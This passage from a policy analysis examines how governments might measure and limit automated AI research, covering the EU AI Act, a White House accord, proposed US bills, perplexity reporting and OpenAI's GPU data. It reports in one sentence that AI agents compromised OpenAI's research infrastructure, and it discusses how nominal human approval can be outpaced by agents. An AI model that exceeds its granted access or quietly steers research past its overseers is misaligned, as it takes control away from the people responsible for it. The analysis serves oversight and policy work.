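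The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But the EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to publish how much of their research is done by AI. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such testing because of an exemption for research.

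### What the accord and the bills would add

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

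The accord isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The concerns listed in the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unintentionally, but not automated research. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its assessor programme.

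On 4 December, the news site Transformer described three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What it could mean for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could include it, if the regulator chose to |
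| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A rule based on release could miss models that stay inside a lab |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | It could cover internal research directly, though most measures would take 18 months to start |

Some people inside the industry want rules specifically for automated research. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model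 to help build the next one.

### What to measure

CSET's January 2026 workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, found that public benchmarks are not enough to track the automation of AI research, and looked to better indicators of what happens inside companies. It also warned that people with different assumptions may interpret the same evidence differently, so even good indicators might not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

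OpenAI's indicators of inputs, process and outputs are the most detailed published so far, but they don't show whether OpenAI trains its models on research tasks or how much computing power that training takes. That information would help outsiders distinguish building the capability from testing for it more than another success rate would.

In November, Pachocki proposed that all labs also report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

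log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and lower is better. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in this formula, a score of 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 47%. At 0.69 it would be about 50%. The difference looks tiny, but the remaining mistakes are presumably the hard ones.

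A lab that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model with the same chips, and perplexity would show the improvement where a count of computing power would not. Microsoft has already reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

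Comparisons between other labs would be harder. If one tokenizer splits a text into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200, models with log-perplexities of 0.8 and 1.0, respectively, would have the same total error (250 × 0.8 = 200 × 1.0), although the first looks much better. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting error per byte of text, which would remove this problem.

The bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only pre-training. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, even though it was far more capable. Most of the progress had come from post-training, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. The score also doesn't show whether people or agents made an improvement, so it can't be used to answer any of the six questions.

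Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own figures, but notes that securities law may make this difficult until the quiet period around its stock market listing ends on 14 December.

### Why a limit needs a definition

OpenAI and Anthropic already define RSI differently, so a rule that used the term without defining it would be easy to dispute. A definition limited to systems that build their successors with no human involvement would apply to no current lab, while one that included any use of AI to develop AI would apply to every AI engineer who uses a coding assistant.

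A lab could require human approval for every experiment, and truthfully say so, while an agent effectively chooses the research. If the agent proposes 500 experiments a day and one person has to approve them all, that person has about 58 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

Amodei's proposed wait has the same problem. The law would have to define "much stronger" and what counts as helping to build the next model. Most people would want to let a safety team test the new model during those 60 to 90 days, but a team could test it on bugs from the lab's current training run and keep the fixes. The new model would then be helping to build its successor during the wait.

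Under California and New York law, giving a model to a third party doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model, so a single exemption covers both building and testing. That is reasonable in a law about public releases, because outside testers need access before launch. But the same wording in a limit on automated research would exempt the activity the limit was meant to cover.

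A better exemption would depend on what happens after the run. It could cover tests that leave the main model's weights unchanged, add nothing to its training data, and don't contribute code or ideas to the lab's own research. Evaluators who need extra training to elicit an ability could use a separate copy and restrict access to it afterwards. The lab would have to keep records and let outsiders inspect them.

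### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI's data from summer 2026 show that a limit on only one kind of model can reduce total GPU allocation only slightly. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. In August, further restrictions on Astra models cut their GPU allocation by 59.2% in a week, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

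These percentages imply Astra's share *a* of the GPUs before the new restrictions:

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*, so *a* ≈ 0.25.

Of every 100 GPUs in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, about 25 were therefore running Astra-class models before the restrictions and about 10 afterwards. Other models gained about 13 GPUs, so the total fell by only about 2.

The restrictions still served OpenAI's purpose of moving a potentially dangerous model into more secure research environments, because less of it ran elsewhere. The other projects may also have been less useful than the ones they replaced. But if a government had imposed the same restrictions to slow AI research as a whole, it would probably have achieved much less than the 59.2% suggests. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where restricted computing power goes.

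The figures also show why an exemption for safety work would be hard to enforce. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPU time for Astra-class experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Those runs were probably worth doing during a pause, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they were.

A limit on total research computing would prevent this kind of substitution, but it would also restrict safety research unless the rule reserved some computing power for it. Reserving that power would again raise the problem of deciding what counts as safety research.

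### Mandatory reporting

OpenAI says labs should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument for a legal requirement is that a lab reporting voluntarily can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing, or change how it calculates the figure so that nobody can compare it with last year's. RAND found no systematic reporting of the most useful figures.

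Requiring labs to publish would also be fairer to companies that are open. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity scores gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its position. If every lab had to publish their scores, OpenAI would learn as much about its competitors as they learned about it.

There are serious arguments against requiring companies to report detailed figures. The figures could reveal which research methods work, or help a foreign government decide what to steal. They could also encourage competition, as critics say capability tests already do. Companies would also learn to improve the numbers they report. For example, if they had to report how often people intervene in agents' work, they could add pointless approvals.

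Reporting also doesn't stop labs from doing anything. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this argument about California's law, calling "mere transparency" insufficient. That is a good reason to have other rules too, but those rules would also depend on reliable information. For example, a regulator can't enforce a 60-day wait if it doesn't know when a lab began using a new model.

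On balance, the case for mandatory reporting is stronger, provided that the most sensitive details go confidentially to a regulator and the public gets a summary. Three disclosures would be enough to start with: how much computing power a lab uses to train models on AI research tasks, how many experiments agents choose for themselves, and whether any tasks or outputs from safety tests have ended up in training or in the lab's own code. Outside evaluators should check a sample of the answers against the lab's records, because a lab that wanted to mislead the public could also mislead the regulator.
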